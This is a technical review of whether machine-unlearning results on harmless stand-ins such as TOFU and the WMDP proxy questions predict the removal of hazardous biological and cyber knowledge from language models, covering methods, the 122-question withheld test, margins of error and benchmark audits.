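# Do unlearning results on harmless stand-ins predict results on dangerous knowledge?

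## What unlearning is and why it is tested on harmless material

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or ability and keeps the rest. The idea began with privacy. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the current interest to about 2016 and the "right to be forgotten" in European data-protection law. A person can ask a company to delete their records, but a model already trained on those records may still carry traces of them. Scrapping the model over one request would be disproportionate, and training a new one each time costs too much, so engineers looked for ways to remove one person's data and leave everything else.

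Researchers later applied unlearning to safety. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns by predicting text in a huge collection of writing, mostly from the web. Some of that writing would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into a computer network. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding wordings that get round the refusal. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removing the knowledge instead, because a model that lacks it cannot supply it, however the request is worded.

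Public research almost never tests unlearning on truly dangerous knowledge. Researchers instead try a removal method on a stand-in, which is harmless material used in place of the hazardous material the method was built for. The stand-in may be a category of everyday pictures, facts about fictional people, or exam questions on biology that is related to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. A good score on a stand-in is useful for safety only if it transfers, meaning that the same method would have about the same effect on the hazardous material. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer is less obvious than one might think from the number of published scores.

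### Forget sets, retain sets and the main methods

Nearly every method starts from two collections of examples. The forget set holds what the method should remove, and the retain set holds what it should preserve. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the usual objective as a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that training drives down:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

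The forget loss falls as the model forgets the forget set. The retain loss falls as the model preserves what it knows of the retain set, and the weight α sets how much the retain loss counts. Without the retain loss, the problem is trivial. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, which has in a sense forgotten the target perfectly but is useless.

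The forget set resembles the test in some studies but not in others. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, and a method trains on the same pairs that are later used to measure its success. Li and colleagues assume no access to their test questions, so their method trains on research papers and has to generalise from those to a whole field, which is harder.

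Methods differ mostly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent is the bluntest. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to make the correct text more probable, and gradient ascent runs that procedure backwards on the forget set. In symbols, it minimises the average of

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A logarithm keeps falling without limit as the probability nears zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues work through a small example in which the push on the weights stays about as strong after the model has stopped giving the answer. They call the usual result catastrophic collapse: the model drifts until it writes gibberish.

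Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), slows the drift. It borrows from a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse half, so that each forget-set answer becomes a response to avoid. The forget loss is the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

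where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive setting. As the answer's probability falls toward zero, this loss levels off at zero, and the push fades for examples that the model has already lost. With $\beta$ close to zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

Refusal training teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to the forget-set questions, using the ordinary training loss with that sentence as the correct reply. It changes what the model says without directly penalizing the old answer.

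RMU works on activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads. Its forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on forget-set text and a meaningless target, such as a random vector. Its retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on ordinary text before and after unlearning. This scrambles the processing of dangerous passages while disturbing other processing as little as possible. Li and colleagues first published the approach as CUT, which derived its target by comparing the model's activations when prompted to act as a novice and as an expert. There are many other variants. For instance, *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) surveys methods that subtract a direction from the weights and methods that attach a second model to steer the first one's output.

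Filtering acts earlier, on the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, screened a text collection for passages related to biological threats and then trained language models from scratch on what was left. Such models never learned the material, so strictly they unlearn nothing. Filtering still belongs with the other methods because it has the same aim and lets researchers study a model trained without the text in question.

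### Removing examples and removing a subject

The privacy problem has a clear definition of success. The unlearned model should imitate one trained again on all the training data except the forget set. Bogen and colleagues report that the literature calls this retraining the "gold standard" (they keep the quotation marks on purpose). Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the original task as well defined for this reason, at least for image classifiers and similar models whose training examples are distinct and known. The task even has exact solutions. Lizzo and Heck describe one that splits the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and retrains only the affected model when a deletion request arrives. That scheme is rarely practical for modern language models, but the definition of success is still clear even when retraining would take too much compute.

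There is no such yardstick for a whole subject, because nobody can say exactly which examples make it up. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with Spider-Man. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him and still leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might remove him, but would also remove a great deal that nobody meant to touch. Their real example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs of the sort people take at Disney parks, and the model can still draw something very like him.

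Hazardous biology is harder to unlearn than a cartoon character because the relevant facts are scattered over many documents, most of which serve medicine. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that a dangerous capability may come from combining facts that are each harmless, so that no single document is dangerous. They rank what a model might have to unlearn from easiest to hardest: identifiable training examples, general knowledge spread over many texts, knowledge whose safety depends on context, and abilities that nobody can trace to any particular text. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, also argue that context matters. Most benchmarks put some facts in the forget set and different facts in the retain set, but a safety engineer often wants the model to keep a concept for benign uses and lose it for harmful ones.

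Filtering only partly restores the yardstick. Anyone with enough computing power can leave a subject out and train again, but someone still has to decide which text to remove. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. Their models are valuable because they show what training without that selection of text produces, but another team with a different filter would get a different reference model.

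Researchers also dispute whether most of these methods should be called unlearning. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes the influence of data out of a model, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They classify techniques that adjust a finished generative model as suppression, and think these have more in common with the training that makes chatbots polite. On that view, gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and RMU don't guarantee anything about what stays in the weights. The literature uses "unlearning" for both, but the distinction matters for judging how long the effect will last.

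*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that guarantees based on retraining are usually out of reach for language models, so researchers rely on test scores instead. The two standard benchmarks are TOFU, which covers invented authors, and WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which covers hazardous knowledge. TOFU's makers can train a reference model on the retained authors alone, and the forgetting score comes from a statistical comparison with that model. WMDP has no reference model. Its questions offer four choices, so guessing earns 25%, and a method succeeds if it lowers the model's accuracy to about that level while the model's other scores hold up. A TOFU forgetting score therefore can't be compared directly with a drop in WMDP accuracy.

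### Why researchers use stand-ins

The most obvious reason to test unlearning on harmless material is that a set of dangerous questions with correct answers is itself dangerous. Li and colleagues say that building one directly would make malicious actors more capable. They therefore collected questions close to the hazardous knowledge, had specialists flag anything sensitive, and took legal advice on United States export controls before publishing.

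Other material is unavailable for testing because it is illegal. Bogen and colleagues mention child sexual abuse material as an example that may have entered the training data of generative models. It is perhaps the content that developers would most like an image generator to be unable to produce. Researchers cannot simply collect it to check whether a removal method works, so they have to test the method on something else.

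Keeping tests private would avoid the first problem, and AI companies do this with some tests of dangerous capabilities. But people outside the company then can't repeat a result, compare a new method with an old one or find the flaw in a score. Li and colleagues give this as a main reason for releasing WMDP, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, so few academic groups could pay for their own version.

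Apart from safety, invented facts are useful because an experimenter knows exactly where the model learned them, and can produce a model that never did by leaving them out of a short round of training. But they must be invented carefully. When Maini and colleagues first asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, for fictitious authors without further instructions, most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles kept using words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". The researchers then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, to keep patterns from the model's earlier training out of the new facts.

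Knowledge that a model learns all at once, from a single known source, is easy to measure because it is unlike what a model picks up about biology over its whole training. The danger of the real material and the law require researchers to use some stand-in, but not such a tightly controlled one, and a more controlled experiment may well be a worse guide to the hazardous case.

### Three families of stand-in

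The oldest family comes from computer vision. A classifier sorts pictures into fixed categories, and the experimenter makes it forget one category or a batch of training pictures. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) contrasts this with the finer-grained forgetting of facts that language models need. In image generators, concept erasure stops the model from drawing a named object, style or kind of content. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) distinguishes it from older unlearning because it targets a meaning rather than a list of training samples. Here a dog breed or a painter's style can stand in for sexual or violent imagery. The boundary of what to remove is easy to draw when it follows a category label, but much harder when the target is something like "violence".

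The second family of stand-ins uses invented facts. The usual example is TOFU, which has 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of 200 invented authors. An experimenter first teaches these facts to a finished model in a short extra round of training, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while keeping the others. The kind of model and the form of the knowledge, answers to questions, match the case of dangerous knowledge, but the model learned the facts in a different way.

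Of the harmless stand-ins, proxy questions are the closest to dangerous knowledge in subject matter. WMDP has 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). *ICCU* also points out that the main contrast with TOFU is that the model already knows much of the WMDP material from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, so it doesn't have to be taught the material before unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues describe what the biology questions test as "biothreat-related yet harmless". Screening made the questions publishable, but it also removed the items that a safety engineer cares about most.

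### What "predict" can mean

To say that a stand-in predicts the hazardous case can mean at least four things.

1. The amount of forgetting carries over. If a method brings accuracy on the stand-in down to chance level, it brings accuracy on the dangerous questions down about as far.
2. The retention cost carries over. This is the loss of wanted knowledge or ability that unlearning causes, so a method that did little damage while removing invented authors would also do little damage while removing dangerous virology.
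3. The ranking of methods carries over, so that the best method on the stand-in is the best on the target.
4. The durability of the removal carries over. Barez and colleagues list resistance to relearning among the qualities a test should measure, because researchers have repeatedly found that knowledge which seemed gone can come back.

A stand-in can correctly predict which unlearning method works better without predicting how much each one removes. Suppose one method removes 90% of a set of invented facts and another removes 70%, but on hazardous knowledge they would remove only 50% and 30%. The ranking would be enough for a research group choosing which method to develop further. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release would need to know the amount removed, and if it plans to publish the model's weights, it would need even more to know how durable the removal is. A stand-in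 can also predict the amounts roughly but get the ranking wrong, because two methods with nearly equal scores may rank in the opposite order on the real target. A study can therefore support transfer in one of these senses without testing the others, and a paper that reports a single forgetting score has usually addressed only the amount.

### Entanglement and frequency

Two properties of the knowledge itself come up again and again as reasons why transfer might fail.

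Entanglement is the degree to which removing one piece of knowledge damages other knowledge that should stay. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) call safe material close to the target boundary knowledge, and reason that removing knowledge of biological weapons will make ordinary microbiology harder to preserve than general history. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes the same difficulty in image generators, where the concepts nearest to the erased one need the most protection. Maini and colleagues allowed for it when they designed TOFU, which tests a model on the remaining invented authors, then on real authors, then on general facts about the world, each further from what the model should forget. But an invented author has little connection to other knowledge, while hazardous biology shares its vocabulary, its techniques and much of its theory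 with the biology that doctors and students need. Tests on such a stand-in could therefore make unlearning look less damaging to other knowledge than it would be for hazardous biology.

Frequency is how often a fact or concept appears in the pretraining data. Krishnan and colleagues measure it by counting how many times the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occur within 200 tokens of each other (a token is a word or part of a word). Maini and colleagues expect people to use the right to be forgotten mostly for material that is rare in the training data, so they modelled their invented authors on a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They ask what forgetting would mean for a pop star or a former president. Invented people have a frequency of zero in pretraining, so everything the model knows about them comes from the extra round of training. Hazardous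 knowledge varies in frequency, from textbook background that appears in thousands of forms to specialist detail that may have appeared in a handful of papers.

The two properties are distinct but probably occur together, since a fact that appears often also tends to appear in many contexts and gain connections there. When a method that worked on a stand-in fails on something real, it is therefore hard to tell which property caused the failure without a controlled experiment.

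## The one direct test: public biosecurity questions against withheld ones

Only one published experiment appears to measure unlearning on both a stand-in and more dangerous material. Li and colleagues ran it in 2024 as a check on their own benchmark, WMDP. They withheld 122 biology questions that reviewers had judged too sensitive to publish, and found that a model that had lost the public material had also lost the withheld material to about the same extent. How much this proves depends on how they built the public questions, which questions they withheld, and how few of those there were.

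### How the public questions relate to the danger

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard: green, yellow and red. Green is basic knowledge that a model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell with energy. Yellow is specialist knowledge that leads towards something dangerous, such as expert-level virology or the reverse engineering of software. Red is knowledge that would directly help someone carry out an attack with a biological weapon or on critical infrastructure. Every WMDP question is yellow. Li and colleagues plan to remove yellow knowledge in order to remove the red as well, while keeping as much of the green as possible.

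This works only if yellow and red knowledge are linked, and the authors describe three possible links. A yellow fact can be a precursor of a red one. For example, research on enhanced pathogens comes before the development of new ones, and the authors expect a model that forgets the research to lose much of what it knows about development. A yellow fact can also be a neighbour of a red one. Questions on a single chemistry topic range from harmless to very sensitive, so the authors collected questions near the boundary. Finally, a yellow fact can be a component of a red one. A cyberweapon has several parts, and a model that knows nothing about them is less useful to someone who wants to build the weapon.

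The component argument is probably the strongest of these, since a weapon with a missing part doesn't work. The precursor argument is weaker for a language model than for a student. A student usually has to learn the early steps before the late ones make sense, but a model may have learned a late step directly from text, so forgetting the early step won't necessarily remove it. The neighbour argument relies only on a correlation. The design therefore gives reasons to hope for transfer, but someone still had to test it.

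The biology questions follow the stages of a weapons project, from the first idea through design, construction and testing to release. They draw on published material about past weapons programmes and on current research with both medical and harmful uses. The paper says that some of the laboratory knowledge included is mostly what a low-skilled person can already find online. For the release stage, the questions add nothing about pandemic agents beyond what the history of past programmes already covered, so the public set is thin at one of the stages closest to actual harm.

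### How questions came to be withheld

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. In the separate screening for sensitive content, each specialist judged the risk for themselves, and the team immediately removed any question that was flagged. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists checked each question in those fields for sensitive information. The cybersecurity questions did not get this second check. The export-control review covered the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations.

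The team also kept red material out of its unlearning method. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a newsletter article from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that built WMDP with Scale AI, explains that even a collection of such material assembled for removal could leak or be stolen. The team therefore designed CUT, the earlier form of RMU, to remove entire topics.

The withheld questions come from the same pool as the public ones. Reviewers judged them more hazardous, but nobody outside the project can check by how much. They are still exam questions about biology, far from the working knowledge of a weapons laboratory. The comparison therefore tests whether results on stand-in questions carry over to more hazardous stand-ins, or perhaps to borderline dangerous knowledge.

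### Two versions of the paper

The result is reported with two question counts and two method names. The initial release describes 4,157 questions and the method CUT, while the version Li and colleagues presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning has 3,668 questions and the method RMU. Li and colleagues replaced CUT after finding that its contrast between a novice and an expert contributed nothing. CUT worked because it made the model's activations on hazardous text much larger, and pushing them to the same size in a random direction worked just as well.

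Both versions report results for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, two openly available language models with roughly 7 and 34 billion weights.

| | Initial release | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions, all fields | 4,157 | 3,668 |
| Public biology questions | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Method | CUT | RMU |
| Zephyr-7B, accuracy on public biology | 65.5% before, 29.3% after | 63.7% before, 31.2% after |
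| Yi-34B, accuracy on public biology | 76.3% before, 30.9% after | 75.3% before, 30.7% after |

The comparison with withheld questions comes from the initial release, which used CUT. RMU would probably have given a similar result, since its scores on the public questions barely differ from CUT's.

Accuracy near 30% is close to the 25% that guessing earns. A rough correction for guessing makes the change easier to read. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks evenly among the four choices on the rest. Its expected accuracy $a$ is then $k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

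$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this measure, CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's knowledge of the public biology answers from 54% to 6%, and Yi-34B's from 68% to 8%. In both models, the knowledge these questions can detect fell by about nine-tenths. The correction is crude because it treats knowledge as all or nothing and ignores any clues in the answer choices, but it will be useful for judging the withheld set.

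### The result on the withheld questions

Li and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on the withheld biology questions with its accuracy on the public ones, before and after unlearning with CUT. Accuracy on the two sets was similar both times. The researchers present the withheld scores in a chart, without giving the numbers in the text, and conclude that WMDP is "a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge".

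Before unlearning, the two models answered the withheld questions about as well as the public ones, so their low scores afterwards reflect a loss of knowledge. If they had been close to guessing from the start, low scores afterwards would have meant nothing. Reviewers withheld these questions because they were dangerous, but the models found them no harder than the rest. The comparison therefore probably didn't measure obscure hazardous knowledge, the sort that appears in only a few papers.

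The withheld scores are good evidence that the method had not simply learned to fail the public questions. CUT did not train on the questions in either set, and it also affected performance on material that its developers had deliberately kept out of the benchmark.

The test may have been easier than it looks. The forget set for biology consisted of research papers, including the ones the authors used to write the WMDP questions. If some of the withheld questions came from those papers, CUT had already trained on the text surrounding the withheld answers. A stricter test would use questions from papers outside the forget set.

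### How precise the comparison is

A score on 122 questions is a noisy measurement. The usual 95% margin for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ questions is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a model that scores at chance level on the withheld set, this is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{122}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8 percentage points either way. A model that was purely guessing could easily score anything from 17% to 33%. The same margin on the 1,520 public questions is about 2 points.

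This is precise enough to show a large drop. If Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell about as far on the withheld questions as on the public ones, it fell by about 36 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

It is harder to estimate how much knowledge remained. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on the public questions. Suppose it had scored the same on the withheld questions. The margin of error on the difference between the two sets is a little over 8 points, so its true accuracy on withheld material could be close to 38%. Corrected for guessing, 29% means the model still knows about 7 of the 122 withheld answers, and 38% means it knows about 20. The comparison cannot reliably distinguish between these two cases. The difference could matter for a decision to release a model, because the withheld questions are the ones that most worried reviewers.

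Both models answered the same 122 questions, so testing two models does not double the sample. If those questions happened to be unusually easy to unlearn, that would have affected both models. The formula also assumes that the questions are a random draw from the hazardous knowledge of interest, but reviewers picked them individually. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than 8 points, though nobody can calculate by how much.

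Li and colleagues report that unlearning on the public questions correlates with unlearning on the withheld ones. The comparison covers two models, each measured before and after unlearning, so there are only four pairs of scores, two high and two low. Almost any method that lowered both scores would produce a strong correlation from four such points, so the similarity of the scores is more informative than the correlation.

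### Why rankings and retention costs remain open

The comparison measures the amount of forgetting. It cannot show whether the best method on public questions is also the best on withheld ones, because it included only one method, CUT. In the conference version's ranking of methods on the public biology questions, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 31.2%, while three older methods, SCRUB, SSD and LLMU, left it at 43.8%, 50.2% and 59.5%. Testing all four on the withheld questions would probably have confirmed that RMU removed more than LLMU. The order of SCRUB and SSD would have remained uncertain, because the gap of about 6 points between them is smaller than the margin of error on a single withheld score.

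The test also can't establish whether the damage to a model's other abilities from unlearning publishable material predicts the damage from unlearning hazardous material. CUT changed each model once, and the same changed model answered both sets of questions, so there is no second measure of damage to compare with the first. Getting one would require unlearning the publishable material in one copy of a model and the hazardous material in another, then measuring the damage to each.

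The collateral damage probably differs. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr-7B. It removed law and economics about equally well, leaving accuracy at 27.8% and 27.3%. But accuracy on jurisprudence, a subject close to law that they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. That drop was about eight times as large as the one in econometrics, the subject close to economics, where accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.2%.

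The experiment also tested only one unlearned model. It shows that when a model is unlearned on publishable papers, its score on public questions is a fair guide to its score on more sensitive ones. It doesn't show how CUT would perform if a developer applied it using the sensitive material itself. Most developers would rather not assemble that material, so the result for publishable papers is more useful to them.

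The agreement may be partly due to CUT's imprecision. CUT disrupts the model's processing of a whole area, and it also removed introductory virology that it was meant to preserve. A method that does not separate ordinary virology from specialist virology is unlikely to separate the specialist questions that reviewers passed from those they withheld. Later methods are designed to be more selective. A method that removed little beyond what the public questions cover could reach the same public score as CUT while leaving more of the withheld knowledge in place, so CUT's result is weaker evidence for methods that preserve more nearby knowledge. Testing a second method on the same 122 questions would check this conjecture.

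As for durability, the authors found in a separate experiment that further training could restore what unlearning had removed.

### Other fields and longer tasks

Li and colleagues consider the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazard, but they did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether removing the knowledge would be worth the loss of general ability. Unlearning biology and cybersecurity with RMU had little effect on the chemistry scores. Zephyr-7B's accuracy stayed at 45.8%, and Yi-34B's fell from 58.6% to 55.4%. The effect of unlearning reached the withheld biology questions but mostly did not extend to chemistry, so the biology result is not evidence about chemical weapons.

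Li and colleagues did apply unlearning to cybersecurity. RMU lowered accuracy on the public questions from 44.0% to 28.2% in Zephyr-7B and from 49.7% to 29.0% in Yi-34B, but they report no withheld set to compare these scores with. The public questions may also be less closely related to dangerous knowledge than the biology ones are. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues think biology is the more promising field for unlearning, because defenders need most of what attackers know about computer security.

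Both sets consist of four-choice questions, which limits what they can show about a model's ability to help with an attack, a long series of steps in which a person has to plan, improvise and find out why something failed. The authors caution that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They argue more confidently that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help. The withheld questions support a narrow form of this second inference, since failure on the public questions went together with failure on the sensitive ones.

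They overstate their result when they write that they have shown lower-scoring models to be "less capable for malicious use". They tested the models only on exam questions, not on a malicious task or a harmless imitation of one. They are more careful in their list of limitations, where they warn that multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks. They also warn that the biology questions may over-represent memorised facts, because many came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, and that relying on WMDP alone could create "a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

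### No public repeat

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published another comparison of an unlearned model's scores on public questions and on private or classified ones. New methods are still scored on the public questions, often with the same small model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations without changing its weights. This lowers Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the public cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, and the study takes its scores for rival methods from the WMDP paper. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also uses Zephyr-7B and merges the public biology and cybersecurity scores into one number. O'Brien and colleagues also tested their filtered models with versions of the public biology questions. Treating any of these results as evidence about more sensitive knowledge still relies on one comparison, which used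 122 questions and a method that its developers replaced within months.

AI companies have tests that come closer to measuring dangerous capabilities, but they use them to find out what a model can do and have not published scores for unlearned models. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced in dangerous biological agents and national security, to write long-form questions about sensitive information. The questions cover five stages in the creation of a biological threat, and another model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. Running an unlearned model through a test like this would extend the comparison beyond multiple-choice questions to written answers.

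Other recent biology tests are also stand-ins. Meta's *BioKnowledge Proxy*, described in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), starts from the laboratory work that dangerous agents would require and substitutes agents with similar properties and less potential for harm. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, so it is closer to practical work than WMDP is. But it also excludes explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that it measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". An unlearning study that used either test would have a harder stand-in but would still need a comparison with the real target.

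Secrecy need not rule out such a comparison. The AI company Anthropic worked with the United States National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier, a program that screens what people ask a chatbot. The agency could not share its classified information, and the company could not share its users' conversations, so they used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial cases to test the classifier. This was not unlearning, and results on artificial cases may not predict results on real ones either. It would be simpler for the agency to run an unlearned model on its own questions and publish only the scores.

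A more ambitious idea is to predict in advance which stand-ins will work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes describing a proxy task and its dangerous target by the same list of features, computing a similarity $S$ between them, and turning that into a probability that the proxy is valid:

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S)}}$$

In its worked example from biosecurity, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 0.88, but this is only an illustration because the two constants, 0.75 and 1.59, are assumed. Estimating them would require a collection of proxy-target pairs for which someone had measured how well the proxy predicted the target. The public record contains only one such pair for unlearning hazardous knowledge.

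## Audits of what the proxy questions measure

Later audits suggest that WMDP scores, which the comparison with withheld questions used to measure what a model knows, measure it only partly. Models can guess many of the biology answers from the choices alone. The texts supplied for unlearning cybersecurity seem to omit most of what the questions test. Models unlearned with two different methods can also get the same multiple-choice score but behave very differently when they have to write an answer. A large fall in the score still means the model has lost some ability in the field, but it is weaker evidence about which knowledge the model has lost.

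### Guessing from the choices alone

The correct answer to a WMDP biology question is often the longest of the four. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which requires no knowledge of biology. A model that followed this rule would appear to know 28% of the answers after the correction for guessing applied earlier to Zephyr-7B.

To measure how much such clues help, the team showed three language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) the answer choices without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it probably hadn't memorised the test. All three models were right on the same 405 questions. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they were probably using the same clues.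 Some of the correct answers may still come from real knowledge, because when the choices are full statements, a model that knows the subject can sometimes recognise the only true one.

These clues make chance level, 25%, a confusing target for unlearning. A model that had lost the biology but could still spot a long answer would score well above it, and a tester would conclude that knowledge remained. RMU left Zephyr-7B at 31% on the public biology questions, far below the score from always picking the longest answer, so the unlearned model can't have been relying much on that clue, as one would expect if RMU scrambles the model's reading of the whole passage, including the choices. By contrast, one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored 40% on the full set and 49% on the 405 guessable questions. The two models differ in too many ways for an exact comparison,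 but the gap suggests that a score near 25% reflects more than ignorance of the subject.

Another of their experiments also suggests that test-taking tricks affect the scores. They trained filtered models on biology documents that another model had deliberately filled with errors. They expected scores on the proxy questions to fall, but the scores often rose. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that text that sounds like biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the test.

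### Two repaired tests

O'Brien and colleagues built two versions of the biology test that are harder to game. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly and keeps the other 868. Based on the published totals, the three models would score about 34%, 29% and 27% on this version without seeing the questions, not far above random guessing. A different model might still find clues that these three missed.

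The second version hides the alternatives. The model reads the question and one answer at a time, and the tester computes

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $|y|$ its length. The answer with the highest value counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length matters because a long answer is a product of many probabilities and would otherwise nearly always lose to a short one. Some questions make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the choices. Removing 197 of them left 1,076.

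Every model that the team tested did worse on the repaired versions, but some lost much more than others.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions | 1,076 questions, answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
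| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Gemma-3 leads the unfiltered model by 8 points on the original test and by 9 on the 868 questions, but the lead disappears when the answers are scored separately. Llama is ahead of Tulu on the original test and behind it in the last column. This reversal is small enough to be partly noise, since each score in that column has a margin of error of about 3 points.

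The question format can also affect which way of removing knowledge scores better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that turns a model's activations on forget-set text away from their original direction. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the 868 multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when answers were scored separately. Of the four combinations of filters they tried, the one with the lowest multiple-choice score, 34.0%, had the highest score when answers were scored separately, 26.8%. These gaps are again about the size of the margin of error. All four combinations scored well below the unfiltered model in both formats, so the finding that filtering removes knowledge is solid, but small differences between filters or methods may depend on the format.

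With separate scoring, the unfiltered model starts only 11 points above chance, which leaves little room to measure how much a method removes. The format is more useful for checking whether a low score reflects lost knowledge than for ranking methods that all end up near 25%.

Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Filtering could have caused this problem by removing too many exam-style documents, so the researchers trained one model of each kind on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap stayed at about 10 points.

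### Whether the forget texts contain the answers

Unlike the audits above, which examine the benchmark's questions, *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) examines the texts that an unlearning method trains on. Its own method picks out the words in each forget text that are hardest for the model to predict, mostly names, dates and technical terms, and makes the model less likely to produce them. It can therefore remove only information that the texts contain. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by only 3 to 5 points.

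The forget texts contained at least one long word from the correct answer for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The search covered every word of at least seven letters, except common function words. Some difference is unsurprising, because the biology forget set includes papers that the benchmark's makers drew on when writing questions.

An answer and a text can share a word without covering the same knowledge, so the team read the first five cybersecurity matches. Four were coincidences. In one, "address" meant a location in memory in the answer but a network identifier in the text. The fifth match, which the researchers call "analogical", was real, but the text showed a command of the same form used for a different purpose.

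From this they estimate that the forget texts teach the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, though one fifth of 46% is only about 9%. Five examples are too few for such a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for one success in five is about 0.5% to 72%, which corresponds to between almost none and 33% of the whole test. The search rule also errs in both directions, because it counts accidental matches but ignores words of fewer than seven letters, which include many computing commands and abbreviations. Nobody inspected the biology matches, so the 92.9% may also be inflated.

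Even so, the overlap looks too small to explain RMU's results, and this argument doesn't depend on the five examples. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity accuracy by about 16 points from its starting level of 44.0%. Suppose that all the keyword matches were genuine, that the model was as accurate on those questions as on the rest, and that unlearning reduced it to guessing on them. The fall would be

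$$0.461 \times (0.440 - 0.25) \approx 0.088$$

or about 9 points. At the researchers' own estimate of 10–15%, it would be 2 or 3. Most of RMU's effect therefore probably fell on questions whose answers were never in the texts.

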